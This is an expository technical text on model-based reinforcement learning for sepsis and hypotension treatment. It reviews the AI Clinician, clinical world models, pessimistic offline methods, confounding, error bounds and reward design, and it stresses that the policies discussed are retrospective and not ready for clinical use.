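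Planning is exact, but it uses estimated probabilities. In this example the vasopressor is the better choice as long as its chance of restoring pressure is above about 0.40. If the estimate of 0.6 came from 12 recoveries in 20 recorded hours, its 95% confidence interval would run from 0.36 to 0.81, so the data would not quite rule out that waiting is better. With 3 recoveries in 5 hours, the interval would run from 0.15 to 0.95. More records narrow the interval, but they don't remove confounding by indication. If staff reserved the drug for the sickest patients, the estimate could settle below 0.40 no matter how many records there were, and the policy would leave hypotensive patients untreated.

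### The AI Clinician

The AI Clinician is a larger version of this table. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) described it in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III and fitted the model to 80% of them. They cut each stay into four-hour blocks and described each block with 48 variables.

They grouped these variables into discrete states by k-means clustering. The algorithm places 750 centres among the data, assigns each block to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups are stable. Each group is a state, and death and discharge are two more. Fluid and vasopressor each had five levels, one for no dose and four for the quartiles of the doses that staff gave, which makes 25 possible actions. The researchers then counted transitions as in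 the two-state example, leaving out those that occurred fewer than five times, and ran policy iteration. The reward was 100 for survival to 90 days, −100 for death and zero at all intermediate steps, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step. Since clustering depends on a random start, they built 500 versions of the model and kept the one whose policy did best in a retrospective evaluation.

A table this size needs many records. It has 18,750 combinations of state and action, and the records used to fit it contain roughly 197,000 steps. That is an average of ten or eleven steps per combination, and these are divided among hundreds of possible next states. The steps are also spread very unevenly across combinations, because clinicians gave most patients little or no vasopressor. The advantage of the table is that a clinician can check any entry. For a given state and dose, the designer can list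 the patients behind the estimate and show what happened to each.

After critics asked for evidence that the table fitted the data, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2019) reported a simulation of 2.5 million virtual patients, treated as the clinicians had treated real ones. Simulated mortality was 22.47%, against 22.5% in the data, and the average course lasted 14.51 steps, against 14.42. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because virtual patients move between states at the recorded rates. A table of counts therefore reproduces the average mortality and course length of its source records almost automatically, even if the Markov assumption is false. The simulation also doesn't test what happens when treatment departs from what the clinicians did, as the policy is meant to do.

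According to the same reply, clinicians had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time in 513 of the 750 states. Komorowski and colleagues present this as a safety feature, but in the other 237 states, nearly a third of the total, clinicians had chosen that action at most 5% of the time. The researchers also stress that the system is a proof of concept and nowhere near ready to use on patients.

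In *ICU-Sepsis*, Choudhary, Gupta and Thomas (2024) rebuilt the table as a public environment with 716 states for testing algorithms. They raised the minimum number of examples per state and action from 5 to 20, and removed the discount so that a patient's survival counts equally whenever it comes. In this environment, value iteration finds a policy with 88% survival, while the clinicians' policy and random treatment choices both result in 78%.

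Choudhary and colleagues attribute the tie to the data. Trained doctors seldom make poor decisions, and the threshold removes unusual ones, so a random choice still picks from reasonable treatments. Another possibility is that doctors chose doses using information that the 716 states leave out, in which case the table's averages would hide the benefit of their judgement. Under either explanation, the ten-point gain exists only in the table, and its makers say that nobody should use it to guide medical practice. Others have applied the method to different treatments. *Development and validation of a reinforcement learning algorithm*, for instance, uses 650 clustered states to choose ventilator settings.

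### Linear and neural models

Clustering treats all patients in a group as identical, even if one has a MAP of 57 and another 64. A model of continuous measurements avoids this by predicting how much each measurement will change:

$$s_{t+1} = s_t + f(h_t) + \epsilon$$

Here $h_t$ contains the current state and action and some recent history, $f$ is the function to be fitted, and $\epsilon$ is random variation.

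In a linear model, $f$ is a weighted sum of its inputs. It needs fewer records than a large table because all patients contribute to the same weights. Each weight also has a meaning. For example, one gives the change in MAP for each extra unit of norepinephrine, with everything else in the model held equal. If confounding has made that weight negative, a clinician will spot it. But the simple linear form gives norepinephrine the same effect in every patient and at every dose, whereas its actual effect on pressure levels off at high doses.

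A neural network can represent such a levelling-off and can let a drug's effect depend on the patient's condition. But it needs more data, and its thousands of weights can't be interpreted individually. So a reviewer has to check how its outputs change with its inputs, for example by varying the dose for a given patient state and looking at the predicted pressures.

Raghu and colleagues compared four models of this kind on 17,898 sepsis patients from MIMIC-III, again in four-hour steps. The state included measurements from the previous three steps. On patients not used for fitting, the mean squared error was 0.195 for linear regression and 0.171 for an ordinary neural network, an improvement of only 12%. A recurrent neural network had the lowest error, at 0.122. A Bayesian neural network, which gives a range of predictions rather than a single one, had the highest, at 0.220.

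They nevertheless chose the ordinary network. The recurrent network's average was good because it predicted accurately late in the stay, but it did badly in the early steps, when clinicians make many of the decisions about fluids and vasopressors. Their model also assumed the same amount of random variation for all patients, so it treated the next four hours as equally predictable for a patient close to collapse and a stable one.

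Continuous measurements give infinitely many states, so the designer can't update a list of values as in the two-state example. Raghu and colleagues searched for a policy by simulation instead. They trained a second network to imitate the clinicians and used it as the starting policy. They then simulated ten steps, or 40 hours, from a state in a real patient's record and adjusted the policy to make high-return courses more likely. They repeated this process, making only small changes each time to keep the policy close to what clinicians did.

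Their transition model was less accurate for the mildest and most severe cases, as measured by the SOFA score, which adds up failures across the organs. So they also tried a mixed policy that followed the clinicians in those cases and the learned policy in the rest. Two retrospective estimates put its value at 12.1 and 12.8, compared with 10.8 and 11.5 for the learned policy alone and 10.2 and 9.9 for the clinicians. A third estimate put every combination between 9.33 and 9.36, too close to distinguish them. This is weak evidence of benefit, but limiting a policy to patients for whom its model predicts well is a sensible precaution.

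### World models with a hidden state

Some more recent models use a neural network to condense the patient's history into a latent state, a list of numbers with no fixed clinical meaning. They predict how this state will change under treatment, rather than predicting measurements directly. Researchers call such a system a world model and call the patient courses it simulates imagined trajectories. *medDreamer* (Xu, Perera and colleagues, 2025) adapted the approach from Dreamer, an algorithm designed for games and robots.

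At each step, their network receives the available measurements, markers for the missing ones and the time since each was last taken, so nobody has to fill the gaps with invented values. It then computes the latent state $z_t$ in two ways:

$$q(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad p(z_t \mid z_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$$

The network computes the first version of the latent state with the new observation $o_t$ and the second without it. Training makes the two versions more similar, until the second can predict the patient's next state with the treatment as the only new input. Other parts of the network convert the latent state back into measurements and predict the reward and whether the stay continues.

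Xu and colleagues trained the policy in two phases, first on up to 50 steps of a real patient's course followed by 10 imagined steps, then only on imagined courses of 15 steps. In their comparison, the first phase, which they present as a way to keep the policy close to clinical reality, did not improve scores on two retrospective measures. The policy trained in both phases scored 0.27 and 0.19, the same as one trained only on imagined courses, while one trained in the first phase alone scored 0.19 and 0.14. Using more than 10 imagined steps in the first phase also gave worse results, which they attribute to drift away from real patient behaviour.

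For 21,233 sepsis patients from MIMIC-IV, the estimated 90-day mortality under the policy is 14.25%, compared with somewhere between 22.1% and 24.8% under clinicians. The confidence interval given for the 14.25% estimate starts at 14.6%, so it excludes the estimate itself. A later survey, *World Models* (2026), reports a relative reduction of 20.9%, about half of what those numbers imply. Until someone reconciles these figures, the size of the claimed benefit is unknown, even setting aside the weaknesses of retrospective estimates.

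It is also hard to check what such a model has learned. Xu and colleagues show that it can reproduce a patient's blood pressure curve even when many readings are missing, so its latent state retains information about pressure. But a treatment policy depends on predicting how pressure will respond to a drug, which is much harder than reproducing a curve from observations. Like the AI Clinician, the policy computed from the model gives more vasopressor than the clinicians did and uses fluid sparingly. This similarity is weak evidence for the policy, since both systems learned from patients at the same Boston hospital and could share the same confounding.

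Several groups published clinical world models in 2026. Liu and colleagues define a medical world model by its function, as an internal simulator of patient states and possible futures. Under this broad definition, the AI Clinician's table arguably qualifies too. *Medical world models in healthcare* (Fan, Cong and colleagues, 2026) applied a stricter definition to 1,455 publications and found 14 studies that met it. Most of the research it reviewed was retrospective, limited to one task, or preclinical.

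*Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (Wu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) connects a world model to a large language model. The language model proposes several doses of fluid and vasopressor, the world model simulates the patient's response to each, and the language model then decides on a dose. The world model was trained on 20,092 sepsis stays in MIMIC-IV and uses the same four-hour steps and 25 actions as the AI Clinician. Larger and more complex versions were not significantly better, which suggests that the records limit its accuracy more than the network does.

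Access to the simulator did not reliably improve decisions. Wu and colleagues tested three commercial language models on 725 patient courses. With the simulator, some retrospective scores rose and others fell. Overdoses increased in all three models, in one case from 2.18% to 2.87% of decisions, compared with 0.19% for clinicians. The models sometimes chose a dose because it improved the next simulated measurements, at the expense of the longer term. Adding a summary of the sepsis guidelines brought overdoses below their original level in all three. Wu and colleagues then trained a language model to use the simulator and report that it outperformed the other methods in retrospective tests.

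The simulator estimates a range of possible next states but outputs only their average, which may be part of the problem. If giving fluid restores one patient's blood pressure but fills another's lungs, the average shows a moderate improvement that matches neither patient and hides the danger to the second.

Other models are designed to show the effect of treatment. *Learning response-aware patient dynamics for respiratory support* (2026) splits the predicted change into the course expected from the patient's condition and a deviation associated with respiratory support. A similar split for hypotension would let a clinician examine the estimated effect of norepinephrine separately. The estimate could still be wrong, because the split doesn't remove confounding. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) warns against reading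 simulations of alternative treatments as estimates of causal effects.

A model's "actions" may not be treatments, so the definition needs checking. *PatientWM* (2026), which predicts each step from the ordered history of patient states and treatments, notes that another system uses the word for physiological events. Such a model may forecast well, but it can't be used to compute a treatment policy.

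### Adding cardiovascular equations

Physiologists know a good deal about circulation that a network would otherwise have to learn from records. In a simple model, mean arterial pressure is approximately the product of cardiac output (the blood the heart pumps each minute) and the resistance of the vessels:

$$\text{MAP} \approx \text{cardiac output} \times \text{resistance}, \qquad \text{cardiac output} = \text{stroke volume} \times \text{heart rate}$$

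*Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control* (Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues, 2022) builds equations of this kind into a neural network. The network reads the patient's history and estimates hidden quantities such as stroke volume, resistance and the elasticity of the arteries. Fixed equations then convert these into heart rate and blood pressure, and training adjusts the network until the results match the record. Another part of the network updates the hidden quantities after each treatment. The state therefore includes quantities that an intensivist knows and can compare with a measurement, such as cardiac output from an ultrasound scan of the heart.

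The equations also show that blood pressure alone can't determine cardiac output and resistance, because pressure readings fix only their product. In an invented example, one patient with a MAP of 57 mmHg has a cardiac output of 3 litres per minute and a resistance of 19 units, while another with the same MAP has 6 litres per minute and 9.5 units. The first needs more flow, through fluid or support for the heart. The second has dilated vessels and needs a vasopressor. Nanayakkara and colleagues report several results in terms of such products. To estimate the two factors separately, the network must rely on other signs in the record or on assumptions.

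Their system is only partly model-based because it uses the physiological network to work out the patient's state but learns action scores from the records with a model-free method. The resulting policy chooses among nine actions every hour and recommends vasopressors for nearly all patients who are close to death. Clinicians gave these patients vasopressors about 40% of the time, and much less often in the last ten hours. Nanayakkara and colleagues warn against concluding that the doctors were wrong. Families often decide with the staff to stop aggressive treatment, and better cardiovascular equations can't correct for those decisions because the data did not record them. Komorowski and colleagues had tried to exclude such patients by removing those whose vasopressors stopped shortly before death.

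*MedGym* (Wang, Kawano and colleagues, 2026), the benchmark that supplied the simulated hypotension patients mentioned earlier, combines equations and data differently. Simplified physiological equations predict the main course of the patient's state, and a neural network learns the remaining error. A second network learns to give the patient's state after any length of time, so the model can handle decisions made at irregular times without fixed time steps. Its random variation grows with the length of the interval.

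Wang and colleagues also fit separate models to individual patients, each from that patient's record alone. These models are useful for testing how a policy suited to the average patient performs on different patients. They don't help a doctor treat a new patient, because the doctor has to act before there is a record to fit. The researchers leave open how to infer a new patient's individual response from the information available at the start. Their hypotension patients also come from synthetic data, so the results are not evidence about real patients.

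### What a model adds, and what it risks

The two-state example shows how easily a designer can replan for a new reward. If an intensivist thinks the reward understates the harms of vasopressors and raises their hourly penalty from 0.2 to 0.7, replanning takes an instant and changes the policy to waiting. *medDreamer* loses part of this advantage because it trains its reward predictor together with the latent state, so that state depends partly on the original reward.

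A model makes better use of scarce data than a model-free method only when it adds something the records lack, such as an equation for blood pressure or the assumption that patients with a MAP of 57 and 58 respond similarly. For a table of discrete states, a model-free method that runs through the same records until its scores stop changing reaches the same answer as counting transitions and planning from the counts. The model can give sensible predictions for patients with few close matches in the data if the added equation or assumption is correct, but an error there will make the policy wrong for those same patients.

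Planning also tends to favour treatments whose benefit the model overestimates. Suppose that 25 doses each restore pressure in half of patients, and the records contain 20 patients for each dose. The best-looking dose will, on average, appear to work about 72% of the time by chance. A planner that takes the maximum will select that dose and overestimate its benefit. Model-free methods have this weakness too, but a simulator makes it worse because the planner can test treatments on any number of virtual patients, including in states that no real patient entered, and each simulated step adds its error to the next. Designers can counter this with pessimism, which means lowering the estimated value of actions or states with little data. Without this correction, the policy may strongly favour a dose because few patients received it and its estimated benefit is too high by chance.

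## Finding and limiting the errors in the model

A transition model may overestimate a treatment's benefit by chance, because its form is too simple, because the records lack a variable that affects the outcome, or because staff chose the treatment according to how sick each patient was. Timing errors, such as pairing a drug with a blood pressure that it had already raised, can add to any of these. More records reduce the errors due to chance but do little about the others. Models are usually tested for accuracy on patients left out of the fitting, but this test can miss confounding altogether.

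### Too few patients, or too simple a model

In the two-state example, the vasopressor was the better choice if its chance of restoring blood pressure within an hour was above about 0.40. Suppose only ten patients received it and six recovered. The 95% confidence interval, by the exact method used earlier, runs from about 0.26 to 0.88. This range includes 0.40, so ten patients are too few to show whether treating is better. If the true chance is 0.6, about one in six samples of ten will contain four recoveries or fewer, and a policy computed from such a sample wrongly leaves low blood pressure untreated. With 40 patients, the risk of that mistake is under 1%.

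Fitting a model to more patients won't correct it if it has the wrong form. Suppose norepinephrine raises MAP by 10 mmHg at a dose of 0.1 micrograms per kilogram per minute, by 15 at 0.3 and by 16 at 0.6. A designer who fits a straight line through zero to equal numbers of patients at each dose will predict a rise of about 3 mmHg at the lowest dose and 20 at the highest. A policy computed from that line will favour large doses, although the smallest dose achieves most of the effect. The average error may look acceptable, so the designer has to check the error separately by dose and by severity. Raghu and colleagues did this for severity.

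A variable missing from the records can make the model's predictions wrong even if it didn't affect the choice of treatment. Suppose norepinephrine works within the hour in 90% of patients whose vessels respond well to it and in 30% of the rest, that half of all patients respond well, and that nobody can tell who they are beforehand. The average of 60% is right for the first hour. But seven out of eight patients whose pressure is still low after that hour are poor responders, so the chance that a second hour works is only about 38%, just below the break-even point. If the state doesn't include the failed first hour, the model can't distinguish these patients from those just starting treatment.

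### Confounding by indication

When a variable affects both the choice of treatment and the outcome, the model gets the treatment's effect wrong. The invented records below cover 200 patients with low blood pressure. Staff treated most of the severely ill patients and few of the mildly ill ones.

| Illness | Waited | Recovered | Treated | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 80 | 32 (40%) | 20 | 14 (70%) |
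| Severe | 20 | 2 (10%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |
| All patients | 100 | 34 (34%) | 100 | 38 (38%) |

The vasopressor raised the recovery rate by 30 percentage points in mild patients and 20 in severe ones. When the two groups are pooled, the increase appears to be only 4 points, because 80 of the 100 treated patients were severely ill. Given the drug's penalty in the two-state example, treatment has to add about 11 points to be worthwhile when 34% of untreated patients recover, so a model that omits severity produces a policy that withholds the drug from everyone. When the state includes severity, the required gain is about 12 points for mild patients and 6 for severe ones. The drug's benefit exceeds both thresholds, so the policy treats everyone.

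To estimate what would happen if everyone received the same action $a$, the designer averages the results over severity, $x$, using the proportions in the whole group:

$$P(\text{recovery if all receive } a) = \sum_x P(x)\, P(\text{recovery} \mid a, x)$$

This gives 25% if everyone waits and 50% if everyone gets the drug. The formula is valid only if $x$ includes every variable that influenced both treatment and recovery. If doctors judged severity from a patient's cold, mottled legs and nobody charted it, the designer can calculate only the 34% and 38%. Records of 20,000 such patients would give the same two percentages with narrower intervals.

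Testing the model on new patients does not reveal the error caused by omitting severity. The model without severity predicts that 38% of treated patients will recover, and 38% of new patients treated by the same staff do. The prediction fails only when a policy changes who gets the drug, as it is meant to do.

### How small errors grow

How far errors can accumulate over a simulated course depends on the error in one step. A common measure of that error is the total variation distance, $\varepsilon$, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the true and estimated probabilities of each next state. With two states, an estimate of 0.61 for a true probability of 0.60 gives $\varepsilon = 0.01$. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$ in every state, and rewards lie between 0 and $R$, the error in a policy's value is limited by

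$$|V^\pi(s) - \hat{V}^\pi(s)| \le \frac{\gamma \varepsilon R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

This is the simulation lemma, which *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits to Kearns and Singh. At worst, a wrong transition replaces the best possible future, which has value $R/(1-\gamma)$, with one that has value zero. A wrong transition happens with probability $\varepsilon$ and its effect is discounted by one step, so the expected loss is at most $\gamma\varepsilon R/(1-\gamma)$. The same loss can occur at every step, and summing the discounted losses divides this bound by $1-\gamma$ again.

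With $R = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is 0.9 out of a possible 10. At $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 99 out of a possible 100, so the lemma guarantees almost nothing even when all the model's probabilities are within one percentage point of the truth. Few clinical models come near that accuracy. Estimating a probability of 0.6 with a standard error of 0.01 takes 2,400 patients, whereas the AI Clinician's table had ten or eleven recorded steps per combination of state and action.

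Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, showed that the lemma overstates the damage. It allows the model to misplace a further 1% of patients at every step, even after the total has passed 100%. They instead tracked the share of patients whose state is the same in the model as in reality, which is at least $(1-\varepsilon)^t$ after $t$ steps. With exact rewards, the limit becomes

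$$\frac{R}{1-\gamma} - \frac{R}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}$$

or about 50 out of 100 in the same example. No smaller limit is possible, because some models really are that wrong. Imagine a patient who is stable and will stay so, and a model that gives her a 1% chance each hour of a collapse from which she can't recover. At $\gamma = 0.99$, that 1% halves her estimated value. With hourly steps, model and reality may disagree about 21% of patients after a day and just over half after 72 hours, the usual length of a hypotension record.

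Lobel and Parr also note that a policy computed from the model can fall short of the best policy by up to twice the value error, because the model may overestimate the value of the policy it leads to and underestimate the value of the best one. Twice 50 is 100, so at $\gamma = 0.99$ even the improved limit allows a loss of almost the entire return.

These are worst cases, and errors in a real model partly cancel. The 2022 survey gives a second version of the lemma that uses the model's error on the data instead of its largest error anywhere. This version adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that produced the data. It is closer to what a hospital can measure, but the added term grows as the new policy changes treatment more, which is what the policy is meant to do.

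Designers should compare simulated patient courses with recorded ones after 6, 24 and 72 hours, as well as after one time step. Fan and colleagues call for uncertainty estimates that are accurate over a whole course. They warn that generative models make it easier to produce courses that look plausible but are clinically invalid.

### Why planning selects errors

Planning favours actions whose benefit the model overestimates, as the earlier example of 25 equally good doses showed. If the estimates have independent errors of the same size, the best-looking of the 25 doses will on average seem about two standard errors better than it is. With four equally good doses, the excess is about one standard error. The Bellman equation takes a maximum in every state and passes the result back to earlier states, so the excess spreads through the whole calculation.

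This gets worse when some doses have much less data than others. Suppose again that 25 doses each restore pressure in half of patients, but staff gave 20 of them to 500 patients each and the other five to only five patients each. The best-looking common dose will appear to work in about 54% of patients, and the best-looking rare dose in about 75%. One of the rare doses will look best overall 97% of the time.

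*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) describes the same problem for simulated courses that stray from the recorded data, where the model is least accurate. Planning also favors treatments that confounding makes look better than they are. For instance, if doctors stop vasopressors when families choose comfort care, deaths will be concentrated among untreated patients and the drug will look more effective than it is.

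### Excluding rare actions and comparing several models

The simplest remedy is to forbid actions with few examples, as ICU-Sepsis does. Nanayakkara and colleagues reduced the number of actions to nine so that the records would cover each one. The ICU-Sepsis minimum of 20 examples still leaves a standard error of 11 percentage points when an action works half the time. With errors that large, whichever of five equally good actions looks best will seem about 13 points better than it is. Raising the minimum further brings the policy closer to existing practice, until it can only repeat what staff already do.

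An action may be rare because it is dangerous or because it was not yet customary, and a count doesn't show which. Requiring a minimum count also doesn't help with confounding. In the table of 200 patients, every combination of severity and treatment has at least 20 examples, so all of them would pass whether or not the model included severity.

Another approach is to fit several models, known as an ensemble, each to a different random sample of the patients. Where their predictions differ, the data are too limited to determine the answer. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this disagreement measures uncertainty due to limited data, not the randomness of the outcome itself. For example, if every model gives a treatment a 50% chance of success, the models agree perfectly even though the outcome for any one patient remains uncertain.

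Nanayakkara and colleagues used an ensemble of networks that score treatments. The ensemble's uncertainty grew as patients deteriorated, which they attribute to having little data on such states and to the varied causes of decline. They also tried a voting rule that gave a vasopressor only if a set percentage of the ensemble agreed, but the policy still recommended vasopressors for patients near death much as before. All the networks had learned from the same records, which omitted families' decisions to stop treatment, so voting couldn't remove the error they shared.

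### Pessimism

Two methods from 2020, MOPO and MOReL, established pessimism in model-based offline learning. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward wherever the transition model may be wrong:

$$\tilde{r}(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\, u(s,a)$$

Here $u(s,a)$ is an estimate of the model's error for that state and action, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. Yu and colleagues prove that a policy's return in the penalised model is never higher than its true return if $u$ is at least as large as the actual error everywhere. If $u$ measures total variation, the proof requires $\lambda = \gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, the largest loss of return that a wrong transition can cause. If $u = \varepsilon$ at every step, the penalties over a course add up to the limit in the simulation lemma.

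A penalty of that size is severe. In the two-state example, where $\gamma = 0.9$ and $R = 1$, $\lambda$ is 9. If the effect of waiting is known exactly and the vasopressor's estimated chance of success is 0.6, the penalised policy withholds the drug once $u$ exceeds about 0.043. Estimating the chance of success that precisely with 95% confidence takes about 500 patients, whereas 25 are enough to put the ordinary confidence interval above the break-even point. The penalty is so large because the proof allows for an error that loses the patient the entire future return, which can be as high as 10, while the values of normal and low MAP in this example differ by only about 2.

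In practice, Yu and colleagues estimate $u$ by rules of thumb, so the guarantee no longer strictly holds. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) describes a version that uses the largest standard deviation predicted by any model in an ensemble as $u$. The paper also reports that MOPO often fails to reach expert-level performance even when the data include examples of it. This is a serious weakness with hospital records, because most of them show competent treatment.

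MOReL uses a threshold instead of a gradual penalty. If the ensemble's predictions for a state and action differ by more than the threshold, MOReL treats the pair as unknown and moves the simulated patient to a permanent "halt" state with a large negative reward (*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Yu and colleagues note that their gradual penalty allows a policy to take a few risky actions and then return to states that the data covers well. That may help a robot, but for patients the threshold seems easier to defend, because a hospital can use the same test to decide when the software should give no advice.

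*MOReL* (2020) reports that no offline algorithm can have a better worst-case guarantee than its method, which also achieved leading results on standard simulated control tasks. The recorded state in such tasks is typically complete, so these results are no evidence that the method can cope with hidden confounding.

The halt state also has to suit the reward. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a simulated course when the model's predictions become too uncertain, and gives a reward of zero from then on. The hypotension reward used earlier is −1 for each hour of low MAP and 0 otherwise, so zero is the best possible score. A dose that took the patient into a state where the predictions are too uncertain would therefore look as good as one that led to a lasting recovery. To prevent this, the designer has to make halting worth less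 than the worst real course.

Pessimism is also different from clinical caution. In the example with six recoveries among ten patients, a pessimistic designer might plan with the lower end of the interval, 0.31, and the policy would wait. With 60 recoveries among 100 patients, the lower end is 0.50 and the policy would treat. Pessimism favours the option with more data, which could be the more dangerous option for a patient with a MAP of 50.

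### Checking the balance between treatment groups

Pessimism addresses errors from scarce data, but confounding can distort even estimates based on thousands of patients. Epidemiologists commonly check for confounding by weighting each patient by one divided by the probability of the treatment that patient received. In the table, mild patients had a 20% chance of treatment, so each treated mild patient counts as five. Severe patients had an 80% chance, so each treated severe patient counts as 1.25. After weighting, the treated group and the group that waited each contain 100 mild and 100 severe patients. The recovery rates are then 50% with treatment and 25% with waiting, the same as the formula gave.

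For a sequence of treatments, the probabilities multiply and the weights can become very large. In *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026) examined the sepsis data set that researchers have used since the AI Clinician, with 25 actions and up to 18 four-hour steps. They trained a model to predict the clinicians' choices, calculated the weights from it, and compared patients who had received different sequences of treatment. On test data, weighting improved covariate balance for only the first two steps, or eight hours. With a simpler set of five fluid doses and no vasopressors, it improved balance for four steps. Cutting the courses short extended this by at most one step.

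Two steps with 25 actions and four steps with five actions both allow 625 different sequences. This fits the explanation that too few patients share any one sequence, although the model of clinicians' choices was also more accurate for fluids alone. If the number of sequences is the cause, a hypotension policy that chooses among four actions each hour would have the same problem between the fourth and fifth hours. Nobody has tested this, and data sets differ in size.

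Two common methods of limiting extreme weights can lead researchers to report good balance when the weights have had no effect. Clipping caps the weights, and Hájek weighting divides them by their average. With either method, balance seemed to improve over the whole course of treatment. But with clipping, nearly every weight in long sequences reaches the cap, so patients count almost equally and the comparison is effectively unweighted. Hájek weighting also approaches an unweighted comparison as the number of patients per sequence falls.

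Spear and colleagues conclude that either the sepsis studies are at high risk of bias or the balance measure is inadequate for such long courses of treatment, and that either way the studies aren't statistically robust. An inadequate measure is at least as plausible as biased studies, since some of the calculated variances were too large for the computer to represent. They also regard balance as a test for hidden confounding. This is harder to accept, because correct weights based on recorded severity will balance recorded severity whether or not an unrecorded heart scan also influenced the doctor.

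### Sensitivity analysis and an apparent gain in stroke treatment

Since no check on recorded variables can rule out a hidden one, sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain the result. One measure is the E-value. If a treatment multiplies the probability of recovery by $RR$, then

$$E = RR + \sqrt{RR\,(RR-1)}$$

After adjustment for severity, the vasopressor in the table doubles the recovery rate from 25% to 50%, which gives an E-value of 3.4. This means an unrecorded factor would need a risk ratio of at least 3.4 with both treatment and recovery to explain away the whole effect. Severity has a risk ratio of 4 with both, so an unrecorded factor as strong as severity, but working in the opposite direction, could account for the entire benefit.

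*Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (Rhee, 2026) cites methods by Namkoong and colleagues (2020) and by Kallus and Zhou (2020) for analyzing hidden confounding in sequences of decisions. Such analysis is difficult for long courses of treatment. If hidden factors could change the odds of each treatment by a factor of 1.2, the weight on a patient's 18-step course could be wrong by a factor of up to 27.

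Rhee's own study covers 44,894 stroke patients from 20 Korean hospitals. The policy chose drugs to prevent further clots, first in the acute phase and again at discharge. The main reward was based on disability after three months, which doctors rate from 0 to 6. The algorithms were model-free, but this does not affect the confounding. The learned policy scored 0.0069 higher than the doctors in fitted Q-evaluation (p = 0.048). When the reward included a penalty for early deterioration, the difference grew to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002). The E-value for this result was 18.37, which appears to rule out any realistic hidden factor as the explanation.

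Rhee also trained a program to predict each patient's disability from information available before treatment, and its predictions accounted for 70% of the variation in outcomes. Rhee then replaced the outcome in the reward with the difference between actual and predicted disability, and adjusted the penalty for early deterioration in the same way. With these changes, the lead fell to 0.0025 (p = 0.291). When the reward used disability after one year, the same adjustment reduced a lead of 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee attributes the original gains to "reward-embedded confounding", meaning that the outcome in the reward largely reflected how ill patients were on admission.

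That explanation is incomplete. Subtracting a forecast made before treatment lowers both policies' scores equally when they are compared on the same patients, so it can't change the true difference between them. The fall therefore suggests that the estimates were unreliable, perhaps because of noise or because the evaluation had not fully adjusted for severity. Some of the change may also come from the policies themselves, since each reward produced a different one. In an intermediate version that adjusted only the final outcome, the learned policy scored 0.0065 below the doctors. Because the estimated difference changes sign with such adjustments, it is a poor basis for treatment decisions.

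The E-value of 18.37 also deserves less weight than its size suggests. Rhee obtained a risk ratio by dividing the lead by its standard error and taking the exponential, and acknowledges that this conversion is not standard. The result reflects statistical certainty as much as the size of the effect, and other choices of standard error give 36 or 302. The study is therefore weak evidence against E-values calculated in the usual way. The lead itself, 0.0101, is only about 6% of one point on the disability scale.

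Another limit is that the problem was barely sequential, because 98.3% of the state variables hardly changed between the two decisions. The adjustment may also remove up to 27% of a real benefit, though Rhee calculates that the gain would still be less than 3% of a point after allowing for this.

A hypotension team could run this test with little effort. The team would predict each patient's outcome from the data available before the first decision, subtract the prediction from the reward and check whether the policy's advantage remains. If the advantage disappears, the original estimate was unreliable. Hidden confounding is possible even if the advantage remains, because the prediction uses only recorded variables.

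A designer can check the transition model against evidence from outside the records by simulating both arms of a randomised trial and comparing the predicted difference in outcomes with the real one. In the trials that Long and Gottlieb summarised, for example, higher blood pressure targets did not save lives. If a model fitted to similar patients predicts that higher targets would save many lives, its designer should suspect confounding and find the cause before using the model to compute a policy.

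## Choosing the reward and testing how much the policy depends on it

Hospital records can supply a transition model but not a reward, because the reward involves judgements, such as how much harm from norepinephrine is acceptable to avoid an hour of low blood pressure. The designer has to express these judgements as numbers, and different numbers can lead to different treatments even with the same transition model.

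In the two-state example, raising the vasopressor's hourly cost from 0.2 to 0.7 changed the policy from treating to waiting. The switch comes at about 0.59. A patient with normal MAP earns 1 more this hour than one with low MAP. An hour later, the first has a 90% chance of normal MAP and the second, if untreated, 30%, so 60% of the advantage remains, discounted by 0.9. Over the whole course the advantage adds up to 1/(1 − 0.54), or 2.17. The drug raises the chance of gaining it by 30 percentage points, one hour from now, which is worth 0.9 × 0.3 × 2.17 = 0.59. In general, the break-even cost is

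$$c^* = \frac{\gamma\,(p_{\text{drug}} - p_{\text{wait}})}{1 - \gamma\,(p_{\text{stay}} - p_{\text{wait}})}$$

where $p_{\text{drug}}$ and $p_{\text{wait}}$ are the chances of recovery with and without the drug, and $p_{\text{stay}}$ is the chance that a normal MAP stays normal.

The policy therefore treats as long as the designer considers an hour on the drug no worse than losing 0.59 hours of normal pressure. Few intensivists have thought about the question in those terms. The break-even penalty also depends on the discount factor. It is 0.73 at a discount factor of 0.99, so with a penalty of 0.65 the policy treats at 0.99 but waits at the earlier discount factor.

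### Survival and blood pressure

Survival is the most important outcome, and the AI Clinician's reward depended on it alone. But it provides only one result per patient. If a record covers 72 hourly decisions, the algorithm has to infer from a single death or survival which of them helped, and the patient's condition on admission may have mattered more than all of them. If a treatment lowered mortality from 15% to 14%, even a randomised trial would need about 19,400 patients in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest hypotension cohort described so far has 15,653 stays. If the treatment raised MAP by 5 mmHg, and MAP had a standard deviation of 10 mmHg, 63 patients per group would give the same chance of detecting that change.

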